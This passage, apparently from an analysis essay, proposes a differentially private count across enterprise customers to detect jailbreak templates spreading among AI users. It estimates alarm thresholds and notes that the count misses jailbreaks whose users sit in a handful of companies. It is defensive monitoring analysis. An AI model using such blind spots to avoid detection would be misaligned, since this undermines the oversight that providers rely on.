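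Customers could instead randomize their own reports, and the local model would work much better here than with individual users. Each customer's review would check the logs for a listed template and send a randomized yes or no. With 20,000 answers at epsilon 1, the standard deviation is about 136 customers, so an alarm at five standard deviations needs about 680. The template would probably trigger the alarm one day before day 1, compared with day 4 when ten million users answer separately. Fewer users are needed because each customer checks 500 people's activity exactly before adding any noise. The advantage disappears if the jailbreak's users all work for a handful of companies.

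Neither OpenAI's announcement and documentation nor Anthropic's announcement mentions a noisy count across customers.

Such a count couldn't replace flags about individual customers, because it would hide any pattern that only a few of them had. But if a pattern was spreading, staff could learn what to look for from the published label, and the automated review could then search each customer's logs for it. Anthropic's safety staff already do something similar when they trace a Clio cluster to its accounts. The count's privacy guarantee wouldn't extend to the search of customers' logs.
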